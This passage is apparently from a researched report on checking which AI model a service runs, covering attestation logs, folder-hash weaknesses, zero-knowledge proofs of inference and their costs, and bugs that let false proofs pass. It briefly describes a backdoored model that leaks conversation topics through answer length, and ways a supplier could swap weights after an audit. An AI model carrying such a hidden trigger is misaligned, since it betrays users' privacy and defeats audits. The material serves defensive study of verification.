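The log had faults of its own. Phones did not check which of Meta's logs an entry came from, so an engineer could have recorded a malicious image in a test log that nobody watched. Meta fixed this. A weakness that it left is that Cloudflare signs each entry separately, without linking it to the one before. If the two companies colluded, Cloudflare could show different histories to different people. Hess and colleagues suggested a link of the form

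Dₙ₊₁ = H(Dₙ ‖ Tₙ₊₁)

where Dₙ is the log's current value, Tₙ₊₁ is the new entry and H is a hash function. This is the same construction as the measurement register described earlier. Two people whose latest values match would then know that they had seen the same history. Meta replied that cheating already requires two companies, and its 2026 white paper still describes a simple log. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent is damage to its reputation.

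### One hash for two models

A hash can even fail to identify the model. Meta records its private files, such as model weights and system prompts, in the log as folders. To calculate the hash of a folder, its software hashed the contents of each file, put the results in order of file name and hashed them again:

H(H(file 1) ‖ H(file 2))

The file names affected the order of the files but were not part of the hash, so renaming the files without changing their order would produce the same hash.

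Suppose the hospital's supplier uses this method and gives the auditor a folder with two files: "model", which contains the weights to be tested, and "old", which contains an earlier version that the service ignores. After the audit, the supplier renames "model" to "backup" and "old" to "model". The hash stays the same because the tested weights still come first in alphabetical order and the earlier ones second. But the service loads whichever file is named "model", so the hospital now gets answers from weights that nobody tested.

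| | First file | Second file | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the audit | "model": tested weights | "old": earlier weights | Tested |
| In service | "backup": tested weights | "model": earlier weights | Earlier |

The hash function works correctly in this example, and both folders contain the same data. The supplier cannot add new weights after the audit, so a careful auditor could object to the unused file. Hess and colleagues proposed hashing a single archive that preserves the names, with a label for each package's purpose.

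The report rates the issue low. Its summary lists the issue as resolved, but its detailed results list it as unresolved. Meta said it left the issue because these files cannot make the protected machine run unmeasured code, and because its internal controls make the attack less feasible. The first reason doesn't address the problem for someone who relies on the model's identity, because different weights or a different system prompt can change every answer without any new code.

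### The right program can still leak

Even if the hash identifies the model, the build is reproducible and nothing has interfered with the machine, the program may still do something its users would object to. Jin and colleagues' guardrail, for example, ran correctly but missed almost half of the unsafe content. Meta discloses another example in Private Processing. When a model needs current information, it can write a search query based on the user's prompt and conversation. The protected machine sends this query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine.

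Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and does not attach the user's identity to them. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. These limits are sensible, but a 100-character query can still contain a name and a diagnosis.

The model itself could also leak information. Hess and colleagues describe a model trained to give much longer answers whenever a message contains certain words. Encryption hides the text of the answer but not its length, so someone watching the network could tell which conversations touched on the chosen subjects. An attestation would correctly identify this model, but finding the hidden behaviour would require testing the weights, which Meta keeps private. Meta agreed that the impact was low and left the issue unresolved.

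### Deployment faults or limits of the technology?

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concludes that the issues were gaps in implementation and deployment, not fundamental flaws in the TEE model. This is right about the four main findings. Meta fixed all of them in software. AMD's certificates already contained the correct patch level, and its reports already had a field for the nonce.

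The judgement is less convincing for the other high-severity issue that Meta only partly resolved. The phone accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, including one that an attacker had bought and broken into elsewhere. Hess and colleagues note that keys from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and that AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those chips. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, AMD can use its revocation lists to withdraw an intermediate signing authority but not a single chip's key. A customer therefore needs the kind of allowlist described earlier. Meta now publishes hashes of the certificates of the chips it uses, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether the chips are intact. Meta could have written better software, but no setting in AMD's system would have solved the whole problem.

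Meta's faults did not break "the TEE model" if that model guarantees only that a genuine chip loaded certain data at launch. But Meta promised its users that nobody else could read their messages. To keep that promise, its engineers had to find every unmeasured file and missing comparison themselves. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Whether a fault is in the chip or the deployment makes little difference to the hospital, because the attestation would pass its checks either way. Reviewers found WhatsApp's faults by reading private source code and running the machines, which the hospital cannot do with its supplier's system. It could ask for a similar review, but it would also have to ask which version the reviewers saw, because such systems can change often. Meta, for example, releases a new base image about once a week.

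## What does a zero-knowledge proof of a model computation establish, and at what cost?

A zero-knowledge proof of a model computation establishes that a company holds weights that match a published commitment and produce a particular output from a particular input. The proof doesn't depend on a chip's security, so nobody can forge it by opening a server or adding an unmeasured file to a virtual machine, although bugs in a circuit can still allow false statements to pass verification. The proof covers only that computation, run on a rounded copy of the model. The fastest provers of late 2026 need roughly 40 to 95 times as much GPU time as the computation they prove.

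### The statement

In zkML, a proof of one answer usually has this form:

given A, x, y and C, there exist W and ρ such that C = Commit(W; ρ) and A_W(x) = y

- A is the architecture, which fixes the layers, their sizes and the arithmetic in each. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, follow earlier designers in assuming that the customer knows it.
- x is the input and y is the output. For a language model, x is the text so far, and y may be a whole answer or only the next token.
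- C is the commitment that the company published.
- W is the set of weights, and ρ is the random number that hides them in C. The company keeps both secret.
- A_W is the architecture with those weights filled in.

The formula connects the answer to C but doesn't connect C to a name or an audit. The hospital can use an auditor's results only if the auditor published them with C, and even then the audited weights may lack the property the auditor was looking for.

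The formula also doesn't keep the hospital's prompts private from the company, which needs each prompt x to compute the proof. The zero-knowledge property only hides the company's weights from the hospital. A TEE is supposed to do that and also hide patients' data from the company.

If x contains only the hospital's question, the formula also leaves out the hidden system prompt, which contains the company's own instructions to the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes committing to the hidden prompts along with the weights, so that the company can't change them unnoticed.

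A valid proof can also be attached to the wrong request. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied services that run reward models, which score other models' answers. They took an ordinary proof of inference and changed the information accompanying it, such as which request the score belonged to or which numerical settings applied. The proof remained valid after all six kinds of substitution they tested. Their own system includes this information in what the verifier checks, and it rejected every one of those substitutions.

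### From a network to a proof

To produce such a proof, a company goes through five steps.

1. Rounding. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which can represent both very large and very small values. Proof systems use whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and the count starts again at 0 after p − 1. The company therefore converts the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers of some small unit such as a hundredth.
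2. Commitment. The company commits to the rounded weights and publishes C. It does this once per model.
3. Translation. Software writes the network as a circuit. Additions and multiplications go in directly. For functions that aren't made of these, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table, which is called a lookup.
4. Proving. The company runs the model, records the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy every constraint in the circuit.
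5. Verification. The hospital checks the proof against A, x, y and C.

Many provers rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. The terms of the sum are a function's values for every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, h(a, b) = 1 + 3a + 2ab has the four values 1, 1, 4 and 6, so the prover claims a total of 12.

- The prover adds up over b only and sends the result, g(z) = h(z, 0) + h(z, 1) = 2 + 8z. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 12.
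- The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and works out g(5) = 42. The prover now has to justify 42, and sends k(z) = h(5, z) = 16 + 10z. The verifier checks that k(0) + k(1) = 42.
- The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and works out k(7) = 86. It then checks that h(5, 7) is also 86.

A prover who claimed 13 would have to send a false line in place of g. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier's random number lands on that point, the prover has to defend another false number in the next round. The final check then exposes the false claim unless the random number in a later round lands on such a point. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws the verifier's random numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴ values. A sum with a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

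In a real proof, the verifier can't calculate the last value because h contains secret weights. Instead, the prover reveals the value of h at that single point and proves that it agrees with the commitment. The prover usually replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of the messages so far, so the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### Rounding one neuron

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose one has weights 0.734 and −0.482 and receives the inputs 1.25 and 0.60. The original model calculates

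0.734 × 1.25 − 0.482 × 0.60 = 0.6283

In hundredths, the weights become 73 and −48 and the inputs become 125 and 60:

73 × 125 − 48 × 60 = 6,245

Multiplying hundredths by hundredths gives ten-thousandths, so the circuit has to divide by 100 to get back to the original unit. It uses the constraint 6,245 = 100q + r, where r must be at least 0 and less than 100. The only solution is q = 62 and r = 45, so the neuron outputs 0.62. Without the limit on r, a dishonest prover could choose q = 10 and r = 5,245, and the equation would still hold.

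The proof is exactly correct for a neuron with weights 0.73 and −0.48, but the neuron the company trained has different weights. The difference is usually harmless, but it can change the model's output. Suppose this neuron scores one candidate for the next word, and a rival word scores 0.626 in the original model and 0.63 after rounding. The original model outputs the first word, and the proved model outputs the second. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the two answers may have little in common from then on.

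Real systems use much finer units than hundredths, but their outputs still differ from the original model's. Solberg compared the rounded and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia. The two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Rounding may affect useful work less than it affects these predictions. On two related Qwen3 models, the rounded versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

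A careless conversion can ruin a model without affecting the proof. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, found that their first fixed-point version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, produced nonsense because their software limited the values passed between layers to 12 bits. Using about 24 bits restored agreement with the original model to 84.8%. They point out that a commitment to the converted model can't certify that it behaves like the original.

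The auditor therefore has to test the fixed-point model, and the company has to serve it. Song objects that commercial services run floating-point models, so an honest company would sometimes be unable to prove the answer it had given. This is a serious problem for a company that wants to leave its service unchanged. A company can avoid the problem by serving the fixed-point model, but it loses some accuracy and needs a special inference engine.

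### Answers, scores and training runs

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prover for single answers built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) describes FlashProve's output as proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. According to Solberg, who built a rival system, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Neither check would reveal to the hospital that the company had cut a reply short, because the shorter reply also passes. Solberg's proofs cover every token, the rule for stopping and any random choices between words.

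A buyer should therefore ask what y stands for. If the hospital received a 300-token summary with a valid proof of only one token, it would be wrong to treat that as proof of the whole summary.

To prove an evaluation score, the prover shows that the committed weights reach the claimed score on a whole test set, rather than proving a single answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) does this with a public toolkit called ezkl, for models up to small transformers (the type of network behind language models). Customers can later challenge the company to show that an answer came from the weights with the proven score. This links the audited model to the one serving the hospital, as the hashes of Schnabl and colleagues do, but without a TEE.

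A proof of training has to cover how the weights came about. In the simplest case, each step t changes the weights by

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ; Bₜ)

where Bₜ is a batch of training data, L measures the model's error on it, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The prover has to show that every step followed this rule, and large models go through a great many steps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the one produced the other. Auditors can then ask for any function of the committed data. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, list searches for copyrighted material among its uses and give an image classifier and a recommendation model as examples of what it can handle.

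The term "proof of training" can also refer to a much weaker proof. *zkLLMPoT* proves a single evaluation of the finished model and none of the training steps, which is why it handles models about a hundred times larger than its predecessors could. A company that had copied a competitor's weights could produce the same proof. The benchmarks also used made-up inputs, so they measure the resources a proof requires and not the quality of any model.

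### What a proof costs

In 2024, zkLLM proved inference for language models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) later measured zkLLM's proving time for Llama-2-7B at 388.3 seconds. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check. According to Solberg, the prover that Qu, Sun and colleagues designed in *zkGPT* proved inference for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on a CPU.

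Sanjaya and colleagues got a much slower result from zkGPT in July 2026. On a machine with 192 cores and 755 gigabytes of memory, it took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as the 94.55 milliseconds the model took to generate its response. Adding processors barely helped, because threads beyond the first 16 mostly waited for data from memory.

Their remedy, zkComposer, splits the model into groups of layers and proves each group separately. To stop a dishonest company from feeding the second group different values from those the first produced, both proofs use the same commitment to those values. Splitting both the layers and the text made proofs up to 6.84 times faster. If that best case applied to the 64-token example, producing the proof would still take more than 200 times as long as generating the answer.

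*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) shows how proving time grows with model size. Another prover, DeepProve, running on 32 CPU threads, took 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, 222 seconds for the medium version and 526 for the large one. Proving time grew comparatively little with text length at this scale, rising by a factor of only about 1.8 from 4 tokens to 32. Part of the explanation, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), is that the work of checking the weights against their commitment doesn't depend on the length of the input.

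The newest provers run on GPUs and handle far larger models.

| Prover | Model and input | Hardware | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, measured by Sanjaya and colleagues | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192 CPU cores | 148 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | GPU | 388 s | Yes |
| Liao and colleagues | Reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 128 to 1,024 tokens | GPU | 50 to 206 s | Not completely from auditors |
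| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One Blackwell GPU | 93 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | About 220 s | Yes |

FlashProve holds the record for model size with its proof for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. Solberg's proof covers about twice as much arithmetic per token because its model, Qwen2.5-32B, uses all of its 32 billion parameters.

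The time for FlashProve in the table is calculated from its speed of about 110 tokens per second, which it reaches by proving requests in batches. Pogorelec reports that its overhead per GPU was about 72 times that of an ordinary service running the same model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The hospital would download 18.78 megabytes per proof and spend about 17 seconds checking it.

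Solberg's overhead is lower, at 41 to 50 times, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to expose a secret model's weights, so the system suits open models. It could show the hospital that a company runs the open model it advertises, but a company with secret weights would need FlashProve or a similar system.

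These results loosen the limits assumed in the trust tiers described earlier. FlashProve handles a model 4,000 times larger than the limit that led Krishnan and colleagues to leave large language models out of their critical level. Virani expected a proof for a 7-billion-parameter model to take four hours, but Solberg's prover completes one for a model more than four times that size in a minute and a half. The computation required still rules out a proof for every casual question, but it no longer rules out proofs for the few requests that could do serious harm.

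Memory may be the tighter limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that provers run out of memory before data transfer speed limits them. FlashProve fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because it loads the weights a few layers at a time from about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

### How close are proofs to everyday use?

*Beyond Training* rated twenty ways of governing AI systems in use, including ways to monitor them, verify claims about them and enforce rules. Its scale has four levels:

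- Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration or scaling up.
- Requires R&D: key components are missing, and filling the gaps may take five to ten years.
- Speculative: the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms reached the top level, which requires only that the technology be in commercial use, even if nobody has shown that it can enforce a rule against a dishonest company. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs the AI system itself. The ratings involve some judgement. In a random sample of seven mechanisms, a second rater agreed on five and rated the other two one level lower.

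The taxonomy dates from 10 September 2026, before FlashProve appeared. By the taxonomy's definitions, zero-knowledge proofs of large models now look near-term. A working prover is available to anyone, but it is a prototype that would have to become part of a commercial service.

### Proving only a sample

A company can reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving only part of its work, provided it can't predict which part. In Lim and Yong's method, the company commits to the values that pass between sections of the model as it computes a single answer, and only afterwards learns which sections it must prove. For Llama-2-70B, they divided the computation into 163 sections and proved five: the first, the last and three chosen at random. This took 1,259 seconds on a CPU server with two terabytes of memory.

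This saving makes a small falsification easy to miss. If only one of the 161 middle sections is false, the three random checks find it with probability 3/161, or less than 2%. An auditor would need 160 independent rounds of three checks to have a 95% chance of finding the same fault. The method is much better at catching widespread cheating. A company that falsified half of the middle sections would escape detection only about one time in eight.

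Those odds depend on who picks the sections to check. If the choice comes from a hash of the company's own commitments, the company can keep changing a commitment until the checks miss the false sections. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore require an outside party to record the commitments before supplying the random choice. That party must also prevent the company from resubmitting to get a different choice.

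Song also uses sampling to handle the rounding problem. The company runs its ordinary floating-point model, and the proof checks that each sampled block lies within a permitted rounding error. With the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering this threshold from a half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, would affect far more than half of the blocks.

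*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces overhead the most. Its prover commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along sampled paths through the network. The hospital can check them in about 12 milliseconds. The method lacks the usual cryptographic guarantee. It instead assumes that different computations leave distinguishable values, which the paper supports with experiments.

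The alternative is to prove a random sample of answers in full. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe one such system, IMMACULATE, which links all the other answers in a chain of hashes so that the company can't rewrite them later. The added GPU time depends on the share of answers proved. At FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7%.

Proofs of a random sample of answers can be strong evidence about the company's general conduct. If the company used a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, an auditor who demanded proofs of 300 random answers would have a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one substitution. But the hospital may care about one particular answer, such as a recommendation that harmed a patient, and the chance that the sample included it is one in a thousand.

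Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand, where someone asks about a specific result and can wait for the evidence. The hospital could combine random checks during normal service with the right to a full proof of any answer it disputes. The company would have to keep the inputs and any random choices from the original run, and serve the same fixed-point model that it later uses in the proof. A wrong answer about a prescription change could do harm before anyone disputes it, so the hospital could insist on the proof before acting on the answer and accept a delay of a few minutes.

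## Can a false statement pass a zero-knowledge verifier?

Yes, researchers have produced proofs of false statements that real verifiers accepted, including one that 7 divided by 5 leaves no remainder. They did not have to solve any of the hard mathematical problems that protect the proof systems. A soundness theorem applies to the protocol as specified, but a real verifier is a program that somebody wrote from that specification, and it checks proofs against a circuit that somebody else may have written. A mistake in the program or the circuit can let a false statement through.

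The company is best placed to exploit such a mistake. *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a study of faults in real proof systems, notes that typically only the prover can exploit a faulty circuit. Some blockchain projects reduce the danger by accepting proofs only from approved provers. That wouldn't help the hospital, because its only prover is the company it wants to check.

### Where a sound protocol can fail

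Chaliasos and colleagues studied SNARKs, short proofs that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. A fault can enter such a system at several layers:

- Circuit: the developer leaves out a constraint, so wrong intermediate values pass.
- Compiler: the software that turns the developer's circuit into equations drops a constraint, for example while optimising.
- Proof system: the published protocol is wrong or incomplete. Several programmers introduced a fault called Frozen Heart because the papers they worked from had described a step incompletely.
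- Verifier code: the program skips a check that the protocol requires.
- Setup: some proof systems, such as Groth16, need public parameters made with a secret random number. Anyone who keeps that number can forge proofs, so its makers have to destroy it.

A verifier can accept a false statement if it omits a single check. In the previous section's sumcheck example, the verifier itself calculated that the prover's line has the value 42 at z = 5. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes a verifier that took the corresponding value from the prover and never compared it with the prover's earlier message. A dishonest prover could therefore combine two internally consistent parts into a proof of a computation that never happened. Jolt's developers quickly added the missing comparison.

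### An equation with two answers

A circuit is under-constrained if its equations accept an answer other than the correct one. Consider the last step of the neuron described earlier, which replaces a negative total y with zero and leaves any other total unchanged. A developer might describe the output z with the equation

z(z − y) = 0

The equation holds if z is 0 or y, and the correct output is always one of these. If y is 62, the neuron should output 62, but 0 also satisfies the equation. A dishonest company could therefore switch off any neuron and still produce a valid proof of the resulting answer. Adding the constraints z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y leaves only the correct output.

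Ordinary testing would miss this fault because the company's software calculates z correctly, so every honest proof gives the right answer and passes. The second answer appears only when somebody deliberately looks for it.

### Which faults are most common?

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities, reported between 2018 and 2024, from 107 security audits, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects.

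| Layer | Vulnerabilities | Reported in audits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 86 |
| Proof system and verifier code | 23 | 7 |
| Surrounding application | 13 | 8 |
| Compiler | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

Of the 141 faults, 124 threatened soundness, and 95 of the 99 circuit faults were missing or weak constraints. The most common cause was mistranslating ordinary program logic into equations, followed by missing limits on inputs. In the second row, 16 of the 23 faults were in verifiers and one was in the setup.

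These shares partly reflect where people looked for faults. Auditors found most of the circuit faults but none of the compiler faults, which suggests that they rarely examined compilers. The sample also came mainly from blockchain systems, so it can't show how often a zkML proof is unsound.

The study found no public report of a malicious attack on a SNARK system, but by early 2026 people were exploiting such faults. zkSecurity, which audits proof systems, reported that a project called Veil had been hacked. It also said that one of its employees and another well-meaning hacker had exploited a similar fault in the contracts of a project called Foom, to keep thieves from doing so first. Rekt's *Default Settings* disputes Foom's account of a rescue and attributes the fault to a misconfigured Groth16 verifier.

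A missing constraint can also go unnoticed for years. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) describes one in Zcash, a cryptocurrency with private payments. The circuit didn't check that a value supplied by the prover matched the value it was supposed to copy. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56057*, someone could have used this to spend the same money several times. The fault lasted from May 2022 until an emergency upgrade on 3 June 2026, and BlockSec says any counterfeiting could have been undetectable.

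Even after the system is repaired, the hospital might still be unable to tell whether an earlier proof was forged, because a forged proof that passed the old verifier may look just like an honest one. The company would have to prove its earlier answers again with the corrected system.

### RISC Zero, Halo2 and OpenVM

RISC Zero and OpenVM are zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs. A developer writes an ordinary program for a simulated processor, and one fixed circuit checks every instruction. Developers don't have to write a circuit for each program, but a missing constraint on one instruction can affect every program that uses it.

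In May 2025, Christoph Hochrainer found such a gap in RISC Zero. It affected instructions that take two inputs and return one result, such as division. A dishonest prover could make the machine treat both inputs as the same number. Tkachov's *Circuit Breaker* gives the example of a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 0, which is the correct remainder for 5 divided by 5.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-52484* (2025) reports that the developers rated the fault critical and paid a bounty. However, OSV's *GHSA-g3qg-6746-3mg9* (2025) lists a severity score of only 2.7 out of 10, which assumes a limited loss of integrity. The developers' rating is more convincing, because a verifier is meant to reject false arithmetic. The fault affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. CIRCL's *GHSA-g3qg-6746-3mg9* (2025) reports that the official blockchain verifiers moved to version 2.1 and disabled 2.0, but applications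 that managed their own connection to a verifier had to switch themselves. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*, which reproduced the fault in 2026, instead gives 3.0.5 as the repaired version, so a cautious user would require 3.0.5.

The fault in Halo2 was much harder to exploit. Halo2 is a general framework for building proofs, and the zkML toolkits ezkl and zkml produce circuits for it. It arranges a computation in a table, and the verifier requests values from particular rows. The table wraps around, so in a table of 256 rows, a request for the row 256 places ahead is a request for the current row. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Query Collision Bug in Halo2* explains that the software treated these as two requests but stored both answers under one label. One answer overwrote the other, and the verifier never checked the overwritten answer.

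Only circuits that made such a duplicate request were vulnerable. zkSecurity called the fault critical but found no affected system in production. It notified the main Halo2 developers and ezkl, among others, and published its account in July 2025, once fixes were available. A repaired verifier rejects the proof if the two answers differ.

The OpenVM fault, which zkSecurity published in July 2026, was in a library, not in the proving system. The library performs pairing checks, yes-or-no calculations that many verifiers use to decide whether a proof is valid. A full pairing check takes a lot of computation inside a circuit, so the library let the prover supply two helper values and tested a simpler equation. This equation is reliable only if one of those values belongs to a restricted set, but the library didn't check whether it did. According to zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2*, a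 dishonest prover could make any false pairing equation pass.

OpenVM's developers rated this fault critical too, and version 1.6.0 fixes it with three extra comparisons. The fault affected only programs that used the library. If a program used it to check many zkML proofs and combine them into one, the program could accept a forged proof even though OpenVM's own circuit was sound.

A bug in any program that runs inside a zkVM can also let a false statement pass the verifier. Google used a zkVM to prove how few resources a secret quantum circuit needed for a step in attacking elliptic-curve cryptography. *We beat Google's zero knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports that Trail of Bits found bugs in the program that counted those resources. Google's original verifier then accepted a proof of much better figures that were false. A proof of a model's test score could fail in the same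 way if the program that counts correct answers had a bug.

All three main cases arose in general proof systems. The Halo2 fault came closest to zkML, since ezkl depends on Halo2. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a fault in a zkML tool itself. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, they describe circomlib-ml, a public library of neural-network circuits, as "toy-level and under-constrained", and they had to add checks before using it in their experiments. Few other cases have been documented, but this is weak evidence that zkML tools are safer, because most published searches have concentrated on blockchain systems.

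### Random challenges from a hash

A false statement can also pass if the prover knows the verifier's random numbers in advance. In the sumcheck example, the true total was 12 and the verifier's first random number was 5. If the prover had known this number before sending its first message, it could have claimed a total of 21 and sent the false line 7 + 7z. This line passes the first check because its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 14, which add up to 21. At z = 5 it gives 42, the same as the true line, so the prover could complete the rest of the proof honestly.

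A live verifier prevents this by choosing the number after the prover has sent the line. Most practical systems replace the live verifier with the hash mentioned earlier, a step called the Fiat–Shamir transformation:

challenge = H(statement ‖ commitments ‖ messages so far)

Both sides can calculate this hash. If the prover changes its line, the hash changes too, and the prover gets a new challenge that it couldn't have predicted. It can keep trying different lines, but with about 2¹²⁴ possible challenges, it has no realistic chance of finding a line whose challenge lets its false claim pass.

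The hash must cover everything that the prover could otherwise change afterwards. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) found that six systems, including Jolt and Expander, left parts of the public claim out of the hash when calculating challenges. A prover could then learn the challenge first and adjust the claim to fit it. Rekt notes that different teams wrote the six systems, using different proof systems, and all made the same mistake.

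Even a correct implementation depends on an assumption about its hash function. Security proofs usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random value for every new input. But a real hash function is a fixed public program, which can be part of a circuit.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this difference to attack a standard protocol. Earlier examples of such failures had involved protocols designed to fail. The attack applies to proofs based on GKR, a protocol that works through a circuit one layer at a time with sumcheck. GKR suits neural networks, which also consist of layers, and some zkML provers use it.

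For any hash function, the three researchers could construct a circuit and a proof that would make the verifier accept a false statement about the circuit. The circuit calculates the same hash that supplies the challenges, so its values can depend on challenges that a live verifier would not yet have chosen. The researchers also showed how to turn any circuit into another that gives the same output for every input but lets a prover convince the verifier of a false output. The hospital would therefore have to examine how the circuit is built, because testing its outputs wouldn't reveal the danger.

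The attack requires a specially constructed circuit and does not show how to forge proofs about an ordinary neural network. A company could still exploit it if the hospital accepted any circuit the company supplied. The hospital or its auditor can prevent this by compiling the circuit from the public architecture with a trusted compiler. A designer can also choose a hash that takes too many steps for the circuit to compute, which blocks this attack but may not block others.

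The cryptographer Matthew Green replied in two posts on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. In *How to prove false statements?*, he welcomed the result as a reason to understand the theoretical models better. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), he warned that such models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. The practical risk to a well-chosen zkML circuit still looks small, but "proved secure in the random oracle model" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, especially if the prover can influence the circuit.

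### Searching for missing constraints

Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, is the defence that requires the fewest resources. zkSecurity's tool zkvmBlast runs the same program on several zkVMs and a reference simulator and compares the results. Honest runs can't reveal a fault that only a dishonest prover would use, so the tool also corrupts single steps of a computation and checks whether an unmodified verifier still accepts the proof. By August 2026 it had found seven new faults in three zkVMs, but none affected soundness. The only soundness fault it had caught was the known one in RISC Zero, which an earlier fuzzer had discovered.

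Takahashi, Jana and Yang (2026) present ZEBRA, a tool that looks for second answers directly, in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs*. For a fixed program and input, exactly one record of the computation should satisfy the constraints. The system rejects honest work if no record does, and is under-constrained if more than one does. ZEBRA starts with the full range of values each entry in the record could have, splits it repeatedly and discards any part in which the constraints can't hold. For z(z − 62) = 0, it could discard the numbers from 1 to 61 together and keep both 0 and 62, which would expose the missing constraints.

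ZEBRA found 11 previously unknown faults in five zkVMs, although four matter only for malformed programs. Developers had confirmed six and fixed three, all in a zkVM called Valida. One of the fixed faults allowed a proof that a program had run when it had done nothing. A leading fuzzer searched each zkVM for six hours and found none of the 11. It altered the computation but used the honest software to fill in auxiliary values, which a dishonest prover can choose freely.

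For 61 of 127 instructions, ZEBRA also certified that a second answer doesn't exist, but only at particular inputs and assuming that the rest of the record was correct. It doesn't cover faults in the compiler, the prover or the verifier.

Some developers want to remove constraints, because every constraint can add to the computation a proof requires. Xue and colleagues found many redundant checks in circuits from ezkl and zkml, but checks that are each redundant may not be safe to remove together. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and that both x and y lie between 0 and 10. A developer can safely remove either range check, because the equation and the other check imply it. Removing both would let the circuit accept x = −5 and y = 15.

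Their tool therefore records how each fact about a value follows from the constraints, and removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it without circular reasoning. It removed 25.5% of constraints on average and reduced proving time by 33.4%. For BERT-tiny, a small language model, proving time with ezkl fell by 72.8% from about 80 minutes. They used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the smaller circuits accept exactly the same values as the originals. This means that if the original circuit was under-constrained, the smaller one is too.

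Formal verification can prove that a circuit's constraints allow only correct results. Nethermind's *Formal verification of Halo2 circuits in Lean* reports that an attempt to verify a hash-function circuit used by Scroll, a blockchain project, uncovered a critical fault that would have let a prover claim any output for the hash. Outsiders couldn't exploit the fault because Scroll controlled the proving process, and Scroll has since retired the circuit.

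A formal proof covers only the properties and software its authors include. Succinct and Nethermind verified the soundness of the core of SP1, another zkVM, but not its completeness. zkSecurity describes a valid instruction that SP1 could not prove at the time. Such a fault wouldn't let the company deceive the hospital, but it could leave an honest company unable to prove a disputed answer. Chaliasos and colleagues add that even a verified circuit is unsafe if the compiler or verifier is faulty.

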